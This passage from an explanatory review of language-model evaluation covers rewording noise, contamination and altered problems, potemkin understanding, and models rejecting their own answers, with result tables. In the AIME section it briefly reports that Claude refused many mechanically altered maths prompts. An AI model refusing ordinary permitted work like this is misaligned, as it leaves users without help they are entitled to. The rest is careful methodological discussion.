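For example, if a model's direct answer is 40% and the probabilities it gives for the parts combine to 30.7%, the residual in log-odds is −0.405 − (−0.814), or about 0.41. Near 50%, a residual of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. On this scale, a move from 1% to 2% is about as large as one from 33% to 50%.

For some of the items, Potash asked every question in three wordings ("What is the probability that", "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that"), which gives three residuals. Here are two invented cases:

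| Item | Three residuals | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, −0.4, −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.21 |
| B | 0.6, 0.5, 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.01 |

Across wordings, the residuals on item A scatter around zero, while those on item B stay near 0.6. Someone who used only one wording would miss this difference and find both items incoherent, with residuals of 0.5 on A and 0.6 on B.

Potash calls the scatter rewording noise and estimates its variance, σ², by averaging the variances of all the items. To estimate the persistent part, he squares each item's average residual, averages the squares and subtracts σ²/3, because noise alone would give the average of three numbers a square of σ²/3 on average. The persistent residual is the square root of the result, or zero if the result is negative.

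| Model | Mean residual | Rewording noise | Persistent residual | 95% interval for the persistent residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.02 to 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.14 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.10 to 0.40 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.00 to 0.32 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.10 to 0.40 |
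| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.00 to 0.25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.15 to 0.48 |

(The columns don't add up because they are different kinds of average. The mean residual is the average size, ignoring the sign, for one wording. The noise and persistent columns are based on squares, so a few large values raise them more.)

GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash have the same mean residual and about the same noise, but Gemini's persistent residual is more than twice GLM's. If these estimates are right, averaging answers over several wordings would remove most of GLM's incoherence, but Gemini would still be incoherent no matter how many answers were averaged.

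The data support only part of that contrast. Gemini's interval excludes zero, so Gemini seems to have some persistent incoherence. GLM's interval includes zero, so GLM may have none. But the two intervals overlap a good deal, and the test does not establish that Gemini has more persistent incoherence than GLM. The tie in the mean residual also depends on the scale, since the average gap in percentage points is 3.5 for Gemini and 4.9 for GLM.

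The name "rewording noise" is also slightly misleading. Potash asked each wording only once, so the scatter includes both the effect of rewording and the variation he would have seen from repeating the same wording. Separating the two would require running each wording several times, as in Faghih and colleagues' comparison.

The persistent part of the inconsistency varied from item to item, so no fixed correction would repair it. All the models were close to coherent on the simpler items that stated every number, where the task is a calculation. They did worse when the records used words like "usually" and the claim had several parts that all had to be true, with a mean residual of 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Claude Haiku 5.5.

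### Do larger residuals mean larger errors?

Potash generated the items from known probabilities, so he could also measure how far each direct answer was from the truth. In every model, larger residuals went with larger errors (rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62). Gemini's average error was 0.41 in log-odds when its residual was 0.1 or less, and 1.68 when its residual was above 0.5.

Part of the link between coherence and accuracy follows from how the residual is defined. The residual is the distance between the direct answer and the combined one, so it can't be larger than the sum of their distances from the truth. If the residual is 1.0, the two errors must add up to at least 1.0, whatever the model. A large residual is therefore a useful warning of error when nobody knows the truth, but this arithmetic is no evidence of a deeper connection.

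The warning also doesn't show which answer is wrong. The combined answer was closer to the truth in 64% of the 25 cases where Gemini's residual was above 0.5, but in only 28% of the 32 such cases for Claude Haiku 5.5. A small residual doesn't guarantee an accurate answer either, since an error of 0.41 is about 10 percentage points near 50%.

These results come from a small sample. The main comparison uses 90 items, and the split between noise and persistent incoherence uses 83 sets of residuals from 57 items. GPT-6.1 Sol had only two residuals above 0.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 had four, far too few to estimate how wrong those models are when they are incoherent. The models also ran at different effort settings, with Grok on low and GLM and DeepSeek on high.

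Potash found no sign that longer reasoning made a model more coherent. When one wording of a question happened to produce more reasoning than another, the residual was no smaller. He looked at natural variation in length without changing the reasoning effort setting, and a model may write more because it is having difficulty, so his result does not show what raising the effort would do. It need not conflict with Humanity's First Exam, in which Kelly and colleagues changed the setting and found large gains from reasoning effort.

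## What happens when a familiar problem is altered?

Language models often do worse on altered versions of problems that were common in their training data. The best models of 2026 handle several kinds of changes that models from 2023 and 2024 could not. They still have trouble with others, especially changes that make a memorized answer wrong.

Popular test questions are widely posted online, often with their answers, so they end up in models' training data. Researchers call this contamination. A model that answers a well-known question correctly could be working the answer out or recalling it. If it then fails a variant that is just as hard, it probably relied at least partly on memory the first time.

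That conclusion doesn't follow if the variant is harder, for instance because it has longer numbers, or if its wording allows a second answer. The difference in scores also has to be bigger than chance would produce. Critics have challenged the best-known study of this kind on all three points.

### GSM-Symbolic

GSM8K is a collection of about 8,500 school math word problems. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of its test questions into templates by replacing the names and numbers with slots. They limited the values that could fill the slots so that the answers would still make sense. Software filled in each template 50 times, producing 5,000 variants. The researchers then tested 25 models, with eight worked examples in every prompt.

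They also made harder versions by adding conditions. One question asks for the price of a 60-minute phone call that costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that ($31). The hardest version also lowers the price to $0.30 after 25 minutes and takes 25% off bills above $10 ($18). Another set, GSM-NoOp, adds a clause that sounds relevant but shouldn't change the answer. These are some of the results, in per cent:

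| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.0 | 74.6 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Changing only the names had little effect on average scores, while changing the numbers lowered them more. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were imitating solutions from their training data rather than reasoning logically. Scores on questions with two extra conditions are poor evidence for this, because those questions are harder for anyone. The main evidence is the lower scores on questions with new numbers or irrelevant clauses.

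### Chance and bigger numbers

Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards More Rigorous Evaluations of Language Models*, pointed out that each model's original score comes from only 100 questions. Phi-3.5-mini got 88 right, which is compatible with a true success rate of about 80% to 93%. Its 82.1% score on the variants is within that range. By their tests, three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the variants and one did significantly better.

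(Two of those four results may come from a misprint. The table in *GSM-Symbolic* gives the base versions of Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B exactly the same scores on the variants as their instruction-tuned versions, although the scores on the original questions differ by 17 and 13 points.)

In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accepted that the drop is not significant on their critics' assumptions, which treat each answer like the toss of a weighted coin. But they rejected those assumptions, arguing that a model which understands a problem should solve it every time when only the names change, so any variation is a bad sign. This argument doesn't allow for occasional slips, which people make too. It does suggest a better test, though, which is to compare a model's answers to each question with its answers to variants of that question.

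In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) ran such a test on 20 of the original models, using a method that allows for some templates being harder than others, and found a significant difference in eight. With 20 models and the usual 5% threshold, about one would show a significant difference by chance, so the effect is probably real in some models but far from universal.

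The variants also had harder arithmetic. The original question behind Mirzadeh and colleagues' example template has 62 toys, but the template allows only totals between 100 and 500. Ivanova and colleagues measured how well two small models add numbers of different lengths, then estimated how much the larger numbers would lower their accuracy on this template. The estimated drop was 4.5 points for Phi-3.5-mini, close to its overall drop of 5.9, but only 0.8 for Llama 3 8B. Other templates might give different figures.

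Mirzadeh and colleagues addressed this by checking the equations that Gemma 2 9B wrote in its solutions. They found that 98.9% were correct for GSM8K and 98.3% for the variants. If each solution had four equations, that difference would lower the score by about 2 points, but Gemma's score fell by 8.

Both sides seem to be right about some models. Długosz and colleagues confirmed that the variants contain larger numbers. When they allowed for this, the difference was no longer significant in four of the eight models. They then changed the worked examples in the prompt to look for other causes:

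- Phi-2's difference disappeared when it wrote a short program and a computer did the sums, so arithmetic was probably to blame.
- Gemma 2B's disappeared when the examples began by listing the given quantities, which suggests that it had trouble keeping track of what each number referred to.
- For Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral, a model trained for mathematics, they found no better explanation than patterns remembered from training.

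All of these models have fewer than 30 billion parameters, and none is recent.

### Five small kiwis

Adding an irrelevant clause causes much larger drops, which Ivanova and colleagues found significant in all 25 models. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

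One objection is that people normally mention a detail because it matters, so a solver might reasonably guess that the small kiwis are not supposed to count.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (March 2026) tested this objection. Apple, where most of the original team worked, had not released the questions with irrelevant clauses, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses for 945 questions. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each clause could reasonably affect the answer, and rejected all but 117. In one rejected clause, officials had reviewed three of a basketball player's shots and counted them as two-pointers instead of three-pointers. That could easily change the player's total, so the supposedly correct answer may be wrong.

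The drop was almost the same as in the original study with all 945 clauses. With only the 117 approved clauses, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost between 0 and 2 points, which is too little to distinguish from no drop.

GPT-4o's result is the most informative because the study used the 2024 version, which can't have improved since. Ambiguous clauses therefore probably caused much of its original drop. This evidence is still indirect, since Apple's clauses may have been different. The filter may also have kept the clauses that are easiest to dismiss, not just the fair ones. A second model repeated the check and approved 36% of the clauses instead of 12%. The two models often disagreed, but the drop was indistinguishable from zero with either selection.

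Ambiguity does not explain every failure in the original study. One question gave the current prices of some school supplies, mentioned that prices were 10% lower last year, and asked what Liam should pay now. The answer is $291, but o1-preview subtracted 10% and answered $261.90. Mirzadeh and colleagues also gave two small models eight worked examples in which the correct solution did not use the extra clause. If ambiguity had been the only problem, the examples should have helped, but neither model improved.

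Irrelevant information can still lead models to wrong answers in harder subjects. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), language models took a graduate economics exam with and without a red herring in each problem. The red herring didn't change the correct answer, but it lowered accuracy by about 12 points, whether or not the models reasoned by default before answering. Models without a reasoning mode tended to give the same wrong answer repeatedly, while reasoning models' answers varied.

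### Adding in base 9

Another way to alter a familiar task is to change its rules. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) did this with 11 tasks, including addition. In ordinary base-10 arithmetic, a column carries over when it reaches ten. In base 9 it carries at nine, so 35 + 47 is 83 instead of 82.

GPT-4 was given two-digit addition problems in five bases and told to think step by step. It was also asked which number comes after a given one, to check whether it understood each base. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

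| Task | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next number | 98.0 | 90.0 | 100.0 | 91.0 | 100.0 |
| Sums, no worked examples | 60.2 | 38.6 | 98.2 | 56.5 | 74.0 |
| Sums, 16 worked examples | 99.9 | 88.4 | 99.9 | 86.9 | 88.7 |

GPT-4 also did worse on altered versions of other familiar tasks. It correctly judged whether a four-move chess opening was legal 87.8% of the time, but only 53.6% of the time when the knights and bishops swapped starting squares. Guessing would get 50%. It worked out the result of 73.5% of short Python programs, but only 24.8% when told to number list items from 1 instead of 0.

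The altered tasks may be slightly harder. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that base 11 needs an extra digit and that sums in base 9 are longer on average. But comparing base 8 with base 9 avoids most of this problem, since neither is obviously harder. Base 8 is more common because programmers use it, and GPT-4 scored 22 points higher in base 8 than in base 9. So familiarity seems to matter even when the difficulty is about the same.

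GPT-4 did more than recite, though. With 16 worked examples, it got at least 87% right in every base, including sums it could hardly have memorised. Models that did better on the ordinary tasks also tended to do better on the altered ones. Wu and colleagues conclude that the same model can both reason and recite.

### Probable and improbable answers

The rules of a task can stay the same while the correct answer becomes more or less ordinary. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, asked GPT-4 to swap every "a", "an" and "the" in a text with the word before it. This takes the same steps whatever the words are. GPT-4 was right 83% of the time when the result was a natural sentence and 2% of the time when it was a random series of words. (The text it started from was also less natural in the second case, so that could be part of the reason.)

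GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the hidden message was a probable sentence but only 13% when it was an improbable string of words, according to *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025). McCoy and colleagues attribute this gap to training, which rewards a model for predicting likely text and so makes likely answers easier to produce, even in tasks where likelihood is irrelevant.

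OpenAI's early reasoning model o1 often did better than other models on these tasks but had the same weakness. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (2024), o1's accuracy on a cipher ranged from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable. It also tended to write more before answering the improbable cases, which also suggests that they were harder for it.

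### Riddles without the trick

An altered riddle closely resembles a familiar one but has a different answer. One old riddle asks how a cowboy can ride into town on Friday, stay three days and ride out on Friday. The answer is that his horse is called Friday. If he rides out on Monday instead, there is nothing to explain, because Monday is three days after Friday.

In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) made 30 such pairs and gave each riddle ten times to each of nine models. They also gave 100 people three genuine riddles and three altered ones each. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of the models, the average of all nine, and the people.

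| | Genuine riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7 | 34.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0 | 86.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3 | 47.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 43.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8 | 57.4 |
| Average of nine models | 84.9 | 50.7 |
| People | 50.5 | 80.5 |

When the models got an altered riddle wrong, 91% of the time they had looked for a trick that wasn't there.

Fascendini and colleagues also measured memory directly by giving each model the first 40% of a genuine riddle and asking it to continue word for word. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced 43% of the riddles almost exactly. The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the genuine version and the less likely it was to solve the altered one. This is stronger evidence than the gap in scores alone, because a difference in difficulty between the versions would not explain why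 memory helped with one and hurt with the other.

But a model that has memorized the riddle doesn't always make the error. Gemini 3.1 Pro had memorized as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 but solved 86% of the altered ones.

Some of the altered riddles are odd questions. In one, a boat is filled with people and there is more than one person on board, and the question is how that is possible. The expected answer is that the boat is filled with people. People naturally look for a puzzle when they hear "How is that possible?", although those in the study mostly avoided this. Fascendini and colleagues accepted alternative answers that made logical sense, but they found the same overall pattern when they scored only the intended answers.

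The results apply to quick answers, because none of the models used an extended reasoning mode and the prompt asked for an answer with a one-sentence explanation. Using Humanity's First Exam, Kelly and colleagues found that newer models that can reason first still occasionally answer the familiar version of a riddle instead of the altered one.

Altered puzzles need careful checking, but checking them with models can introduce bias. For *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), two annotators rewrote open-ended riddles as questions with fixed answers, tried them on the models, and revised them until the models' answers agreed and were based on correct reasoning. This process finds loopholes the annotators missed, but it may also remove fair questions that are hard for models.

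### Newer models and well-known problems

Problems from AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, are harder than school arithmetic. Two studies from 2026 altered them in different ways.

*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applied 13 mechanical changes to the text of the problems. The leading models were mostly unaffected, except that Claude refused many of the altered prompts. Models with publicly available weights did much worse, and the worst affected lost 54% of their accuracy on average. However, the changes kept the original answers, so a model that recognised a disguised problem could still benefit from having seen it before.

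*VeRA* (2026) tested 16 models on fresh variants of well-known problems. As a control, it used the same process to make variants of Beyond-AIME, a set of problems that are at least as hard but have not circulated as widely. Scores on the control did not drop, which suggests that the process did not make problems harder. Scores on the well-known problems fell 13.2 points more than scores on the control, and all 16 models showed the effect.

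Scores also fell more on older problems. When Gemini 3 Pro wrote the variants, scores fell by 12.8 points on problems from 2024 and by 6.9 on problems from 2025. When Claude Opus 4.6 wrote them, the drops were 15.1 points for 2024 and 6.3 for 2025. Older problems have had longer to spread online and into training data, so contamination would produce this pattern.

*MemoReason* (2026) found a similar contrast. It replaced the people and things in a document with fictitious ones and asked questions that require reasoning about the text. All nine models did significantly worse when the replacement changed the correct answer, but only three did when the answer stayed the same. Altered riddles fit this pattern, as do the two AIME studies, at least for the leading models. The red herrings in the economics exam are an exception, because they caused errors without changing the correct answer.

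The leading models no longer seem to show a large drop in accuracy when an irrelevant clause is added to a school arithmetic problem, and much of GPT-4o's drop may never have been a reasoning failure. Models still had an advantage on well-known problems in 2026. The base-9 and cipher results come from 2023 and 2024 models and may not hold for current ones.

### When the test becomes familiar

Altered problems can also end up in training data. Apple published the 5,000 variants with new names and numbers in 2024, so a high score on them is weaker evidence of competence now than it was then.

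Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023), in *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning*, studied the effects of deliberately training on a test suite. They fine-tuned models on suites like CheckList but left some tests out of the training data. Some runs left out a single behaviour, others a group of related behaviours, and others every test of one type. This let them check whether the models had learned anything beyond the tests used in training.

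Simple fine-tuning on the tests generalised poorly to the held-back ones and made the models worse at the ordinary task. Mixing ordinary examples into the training reduced this decline, and more sophisticated training methods generalised better. Scores on some held-back tests improved, so training on a suite has some use, but a model can pass the tests it was trained on and still fail closely related ones.

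Mirzadeh and colleagues saw something similar on a smaller scale. They trained Phi-3.5 on 10,000 problems with one extra condition. The model got slightly better at new problems of that kind and worse at problems with two extra conditions.

A model can't have memorised the exact answers to fresh variants or a private test, but it may have practised on thousands of problems of the same type. A developer could generate its own variants from similar templates, and a model trained on them might learn a narrow method that works on little beyond those templates. The new questions may also be easier or harder than the old ones, which is why a control set like the one in *VeRA* is useful.

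Keeping test questions private also prevents outsiders from checking them for mistakes. The dispute over irrelevant clauses would be much easier to settle if Apple had released its questions. Test makers can get some of the benefits of both secrecy and openness by publishing each set of questions after using it and writing a new set for the next round.

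## Does a passed test show in a model what it shows in a person?

A passed test does not necessarily show the same thing in a model as in a person. A passed exam is good evidence that a person understands the material because people tend to misunderstand things in a few predictable ways, which a good exam detects. Models may misunderstand in other ways, so a model can pass the same exam and still misapply what it seemed to know. Experiments on models from 2024 and early 2025 found many apparent cases of this, but did not measure how well people do on the same tasks.

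### Why a definition is good evidence in a person

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) makes the argument with examples such as the haiku, a three-line poem with 5, 7 and 5 syllables. Someone who understands the concept can define a haiku, write one on any subject and recognise one. Examiners can't check every possible poem, so they might ask for a definition and infer the rest. This works because people's mistakes are usually systematic. A person who thinks the middle line has eight syllables will say so in the definition and make the same mistake in every haiku.

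Mancoridis and colleagues define an interpretation of a concept as a rule that marks every relevant piece of text, whether a definition or an example, as valid or invalid. Only one interpretation is correct. A keystone set is a minimal set of questions that a person can get entirely right only with the correct interpretation. In this invented example, each cell shows whether someone would accept the text as valid:

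| | Definition: "5, 7 and 5 syllables" | A 5-7-5 poem | A 5-8-5 poem | A 4-4-4 poem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct interpretation | yes | yes | no | no |
| Person who thinks the pattern is 5-8-5 | no | no | yes | no |
| Person who thinks any three lines will do | no | yes | yes | yes |
| A model | yes | yes | yes | no |

If people make only these two mistakes, the definition alone is a keystone set, because anyone who makes either mistake gets it wrong. The 5-7-5 poem alone is not, because the person who accepts any three lines gets it right. The model gets the definition right but accepts the 5-8-5 poem. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake Potemkin villages, and call each question that such a model gets wrong a potemkin.

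An exam designed for people is a valid test of a model if the model can misunderstand only in ways that people do. Without that assumption, a score of 95% on a random sample of exam questions still predicts a score of about 95% on other questions of the same kind, but it doesn't show that the model can do the other things a person with that score could do.

The logic is sound, but the premise about people is too strong. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that students often memorise definitions they can't apply. It would be enough for the argument if a correct definition predicted correct use better in people than in models. But testing that requires measuring, in both people and models, how often a correct definition is followed by correct use.

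### Defining a concept and using it

Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. They graded the 224 definitions themselves and found 94.2% correct. They then looked at how well each model used the concepts it had defined correctly, in three kinds of task:

- Classifying means deciding whether something is an example of the concept.
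- Generating means writing an example that meets extra conditions, such as an analogy about friendship that uses dialogue and includes the word "gravity".
- Editing means changing a text or a game so that it becomes an example or stops being one, for instance by completing a haiku with missing words.

They call the failure rate on these tasks the potemkin rate. For generating and editing, it is simply the share of wrong answers. Classification questions have two possible answers, so guessing gets half of them right, and the rate is doubled to make guessing score 1:

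potemkin rate = 2 × (1 − accuracy)

A classification rate of 0.55 therefore means that 27.5% of the answers were wrong.

| Model | Classifying, potemkin rate | Classifying, wrong answers | Generating, wrong answers | Editing, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.49 | 25% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 27% | 38% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.57 | 29% | 38% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 24% | 39% | 52% |
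| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.54 | 27% | 41% | 43% |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.57 | 29% | 43% | 36% |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.66 | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| All seven | 0.55 | 28% | 40% | 40% |

(The LessWrong post halves all three rates, which makes generating and editing look twice as good as they were. GPT-4o's rate of 0.78 for generating in game theory, for example, is 7 failures out of 9.)

In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained that the first and third lines rhyme in an ABAB rhyme scheme. When it then had to complete a poem whose first line ended in "out", it ended the third line with "soft". When asked whether the two words rhyme, it answered that they do not.

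### Would people do better?

Mancoridis and colleagues judged "qualitatively" that the tasks were not too hard for people, and chose to print examples of failures that they thought people would not make. In their summary for general readers, they say that anyone who understood the concept would handle the failed tasks easily. That is plausible for the rhyme, but such judgements can be wrong, as they were for some of the original questions in Humanity's First Exam. A fair comparison would give the potemkin tasks to people who had first written correct definitions.

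Some of the tasks look difficult. Averaged over the seven models, the failure rate for generating was about 71% in game theory, 40% for literary techniques and 16% for psychological biases. One game-theory task asked for a three-by-three table of payoffs with no repeated numbers and an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes (those where nobody can do better without someone else doing worse). A person could understand Pareto optimality well and still get this wrong.

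Another task seems impossible. It required a symmetric game in which no number appeared twice in the table, even across the two players' payoffs. But in a symmetric game, both players have the same possible payoffs, so every number must appear at least twice.

Game theory also supplied 630 of the 791 editing tasks, so the overall failure rate for editing mostly reflects that subject.

The models made the most classification errors on psychological biases, where they got about 35% of the answers wrong, compared with 21% in game theory. For the bias questions, they had to decide whether the writers of Reddit posts showed biases such as "naive cynicism", and their answers were graded against the majority view of three psychologists. A two-to-one vote counted as much as a unanimous one, so some of the models' errors may be reasonable disagreements.

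These problems make the size of the failure rates doubtful, but they don't explain GPT-4o's rhyme.

Asking for a single definition may also be too easy a test, so Mancoridis and colleagues simulated a stricter one that required a correct definition and up to four correct classifications. They counted a concept as understood if the model then answered ten more classification questions correctly. The share of concepts understood rose from 0.19 when the test required only a definition to 0.40 when it also required four classifications.

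Ten correct answers in a row is a demanding standard, though. If errors are independent, a model that answers each question correctly 85% of the time will get all ten right about 20% of the time, and one that is correct 91% of the time will do so about 39% of the time. The models with low scores may therefore still answer single questions fairly well.

### Holding the knowledge fixed

Other studies have found similar gaps between knowing a concept and using it. In *CORE* (2025), models that failed a mathematics exercise could usually still describe the concept behind it correctly. But the check covered only failed exercises, so it can't show how often a model that can describe a concept will misuse it.

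*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compared how well models recognise a character's mental state with how well they use it to answer questions about the character's behaviour. On one set of stories, a Llama model scored 99.4% on recognition and 27.5% on use, and every model had a gap of at least 21 points. Help in the prompt or further training closed part of the gap, so at least some of the failures were not due to a fixed limit on the models' abilities.

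*KLEAR* (2026) tested eight models in Korean with questions that need the same knowledge but increasing levels of application. No model did better at the highest level than at the middle one. When the prompt supplied the knowledge, all but one model scored between 83.3% and 100% at the middle level, but scores at the highest level ranged from 62.7% to 94.3%. Missing knowledge therefore can't explain all the failures at the highest level. People would probably find those questions harder too, so the pattern alone doesn't show that models misunderstand in unusual ways.

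### When a model rejects its own answer

Researchers can also look for misunderstandings without an answer key, by asking a model a question and then asking it separately whether its answer is right. In *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models*, Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) use the term "generator-validator consistency" for agreement between the two responses. In September 2023, ChatGPT correctly answered that 7 + 8 is 15, but replied "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15 was true or false.

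A model that approves everything would always pass this check. To prevent this, Li and colleagues asked for both correct and incorrect answers, or made the model choose between two options in random order, so that a model that always gave the same verdict would score about 50%. GPT-4 averaged 75.8%, with 95.3% consistency on factual questions but only 62.0% on an arithmetic puzzle.

Mancoridis and colleagues ran a similar test on nine models. They asked each model for five examples and five non-examples of each of the 32 concepts, then asked it to classify its own answers. Their incoherence score is the share of mismatches, doubled so that guessing scores 1. On this scale, GPT-4's result in Li and colleagues' tests would be about 0.48.

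They also built an automated test from MMLU, the broad multiple-choice exam:

1. The model answers an exam question correctly.
2. It writes five related questions and answers them.
3. It writes a second version of each answer with a subtle error.
4. In a separate prompt, it grades an answer as correct or incorrect.

The model fails when it rejects an answer meant to be correct or accepts one meant to be wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues again double the share of failures and call the result a lower bound on the potemkin rate.

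| Model | Incoherence | "Lower bound" |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 0.03 | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.09 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.13 | 0.82 |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 0.16 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.19 | 0.82 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4o | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| All nine | 0.22 | 0.62 |

They call it a lower bound because a model that rejects its own answer has made a mistake in either the answer or the grading, while a wrong answer that it approves isn't counted. In their example, one person's father's grandfather and another person's mother's grandfather were brothers. Claude Sonnet 4 correctly answered that the two people were third cousins, then graded this as wrong. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) also found models rejecting correct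 definitions of software terms.

However, the reasoning applies at most to the figure before doubling, which averages 31%, not 62%. It also depends on every mistake being a misunderstanding, but a model can fail because of a slip, because the question it invented has no clear answer, or because the "subtle error" it wrote is not an error.

### Why the two scores disagree

The three reasoning models scored between 0.03 and 0.16 on incoherence but between 0.50 and 0.66 on the lower bound. Without the doubling, o3-mini was inconsistent on about 1.5% of its examples but on 33% of the answers it graded. Across all nine models, the correlation between the two scores is −0.52. With so few models, the negative correlation could be chance, but two good measures of the same thing should have a clear positive correlation.

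The tests probably measure different things. In the incoherence test, the model generates its own examples, which may all be textbook cases. *RankAlign* (2025) makes a similar objection to Li and colleagues' method, which checks the model's own answers but no other possible answers. A model that makes the same mistake when writing examples and when classifying them will also appear perfectly coherent.

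The automated test uses new questions, and the grading prompt tells the model to accept an answer only if everything in it, including the reasoning, is "completely correct". A reasoning model may object to more small faults. It may also make errors that are harder to spot. Either would worsen its score without showing that it understands less. These explanations are untested, but reporting wrongly rejected answers and missed errors separately would help check them.

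High incoherence scores are ambiguous too. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.04 in game theory, but a model that called everything an example, or called nothing an example, would score 1. The result could therefore come from a preference for one answer rather than from conflicting ideas about the concepts.

A model can reject its own answer without contradicting itself. Suppose it gives answer A a 40% chance of being right, B 35% and C 25%. A is the best choice if it has to pick one, but if someone then asks whether A is correct, the best reply is "no", because A has a 60% chance of being wrong.

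A model can also approve an answer that it would hardly ever give. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, use the question "What's an example of a noble gas?" Helium and oganesson are both correct, but a model is much more likely to say helium. For an idealised agent that never gives an answer it believes to be wrong, they prove that

V / (1 − V) = (G / W) × r

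V is the probability that the agent judges an answer correct. G is the probability that the agent gives that answer when asked for a correct one, and W is the probability that it gives the same answer when asked for an incorrect one. The factor r allows for differences in how the agent chooses among correct and incorrect answers, though Rodriguez and colleagues treat it as 1 in practice. If a model answers "oganesson" 0.1% of the time when asked for a noble gas and 0.001% of the time when asked for something that isn't one, the odds are 100 to 1 that it will judge oganesson to be a noble gas. A model can therefore rarely give an answer and still confidently judge it correct without being inconsistent.

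### Writing better than judging

*The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) proposed that models can produce expert-like work without the understanding that people would need to produce it. It compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 language datasets, both at writing a response and at picking the right one from a list. On 10 of the datasets, at least one model beat people at writing but lost to them at picking. GPT-4 chose the best summary of an article 100% of the time when the wrong options were clearly off topic but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong, while people's accuracy stayed high.

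Unlike the potemkin experiments, this study measured people. But the human-written responses came from the datasets, and crowd workers chose between responses, so the study did not test whether the same person could do both. In a second experiment, models answered questions about text that a model had written. The study assumed, without testing, that people would answer nearly all such questions about their own writing correctly.

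Models sometimes judge better than they write. In the potemkin experiment, they got 28% of the classification tasks wrong and 40% of the generation tasks wrong. Rodriguez and colleagues deliberately chose tasks where models judge better than they write.

### Does one mistake count as misunderstanding?

Under Mancoridis and colleagues' formal definition, a model has potemkin understanding if it passes the keystone set but gets anything else wrong. Taken literally, this means that someone who miscounts the syllables in one poem doesn't understand haikus. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026), a review of how philosophers and scientists use the word "understanding", treats understanding as a matter of degree. On that view, a model could count as partly understanding Pareto optimality if it can define the concept and recognise most examples but can't build a complicated game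 when asked.

The review also distinguishes treating good performance as understanding from treating it only as evidence of understanding. On either view, what a score shows depends on the experience and abilities that usually accompany it. A law student who does well on the bar exam probably also has relevant experience and can apply the law to new cases. GPT-4 scored in the top 10% on the exam, according to the review, but it had no experience of legal practice and may not generalise as well as a student with the same score. A better way to find out whether a model can draft a contract is to test it on drafting contracts.

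## Does a failed test show that the ability is missing?

A failed test does not by itself show that the ability is missing. The model may have failed because of the answer format or some other part of the task, and sometimes the test itself is wrong. But such explanations are easy to invent after a failure. An explanation is believable only if the model passes once the supposed obstacle is removed, and still fails after a similar change that leaves the obstacle in place.

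### Excuses for people and for models

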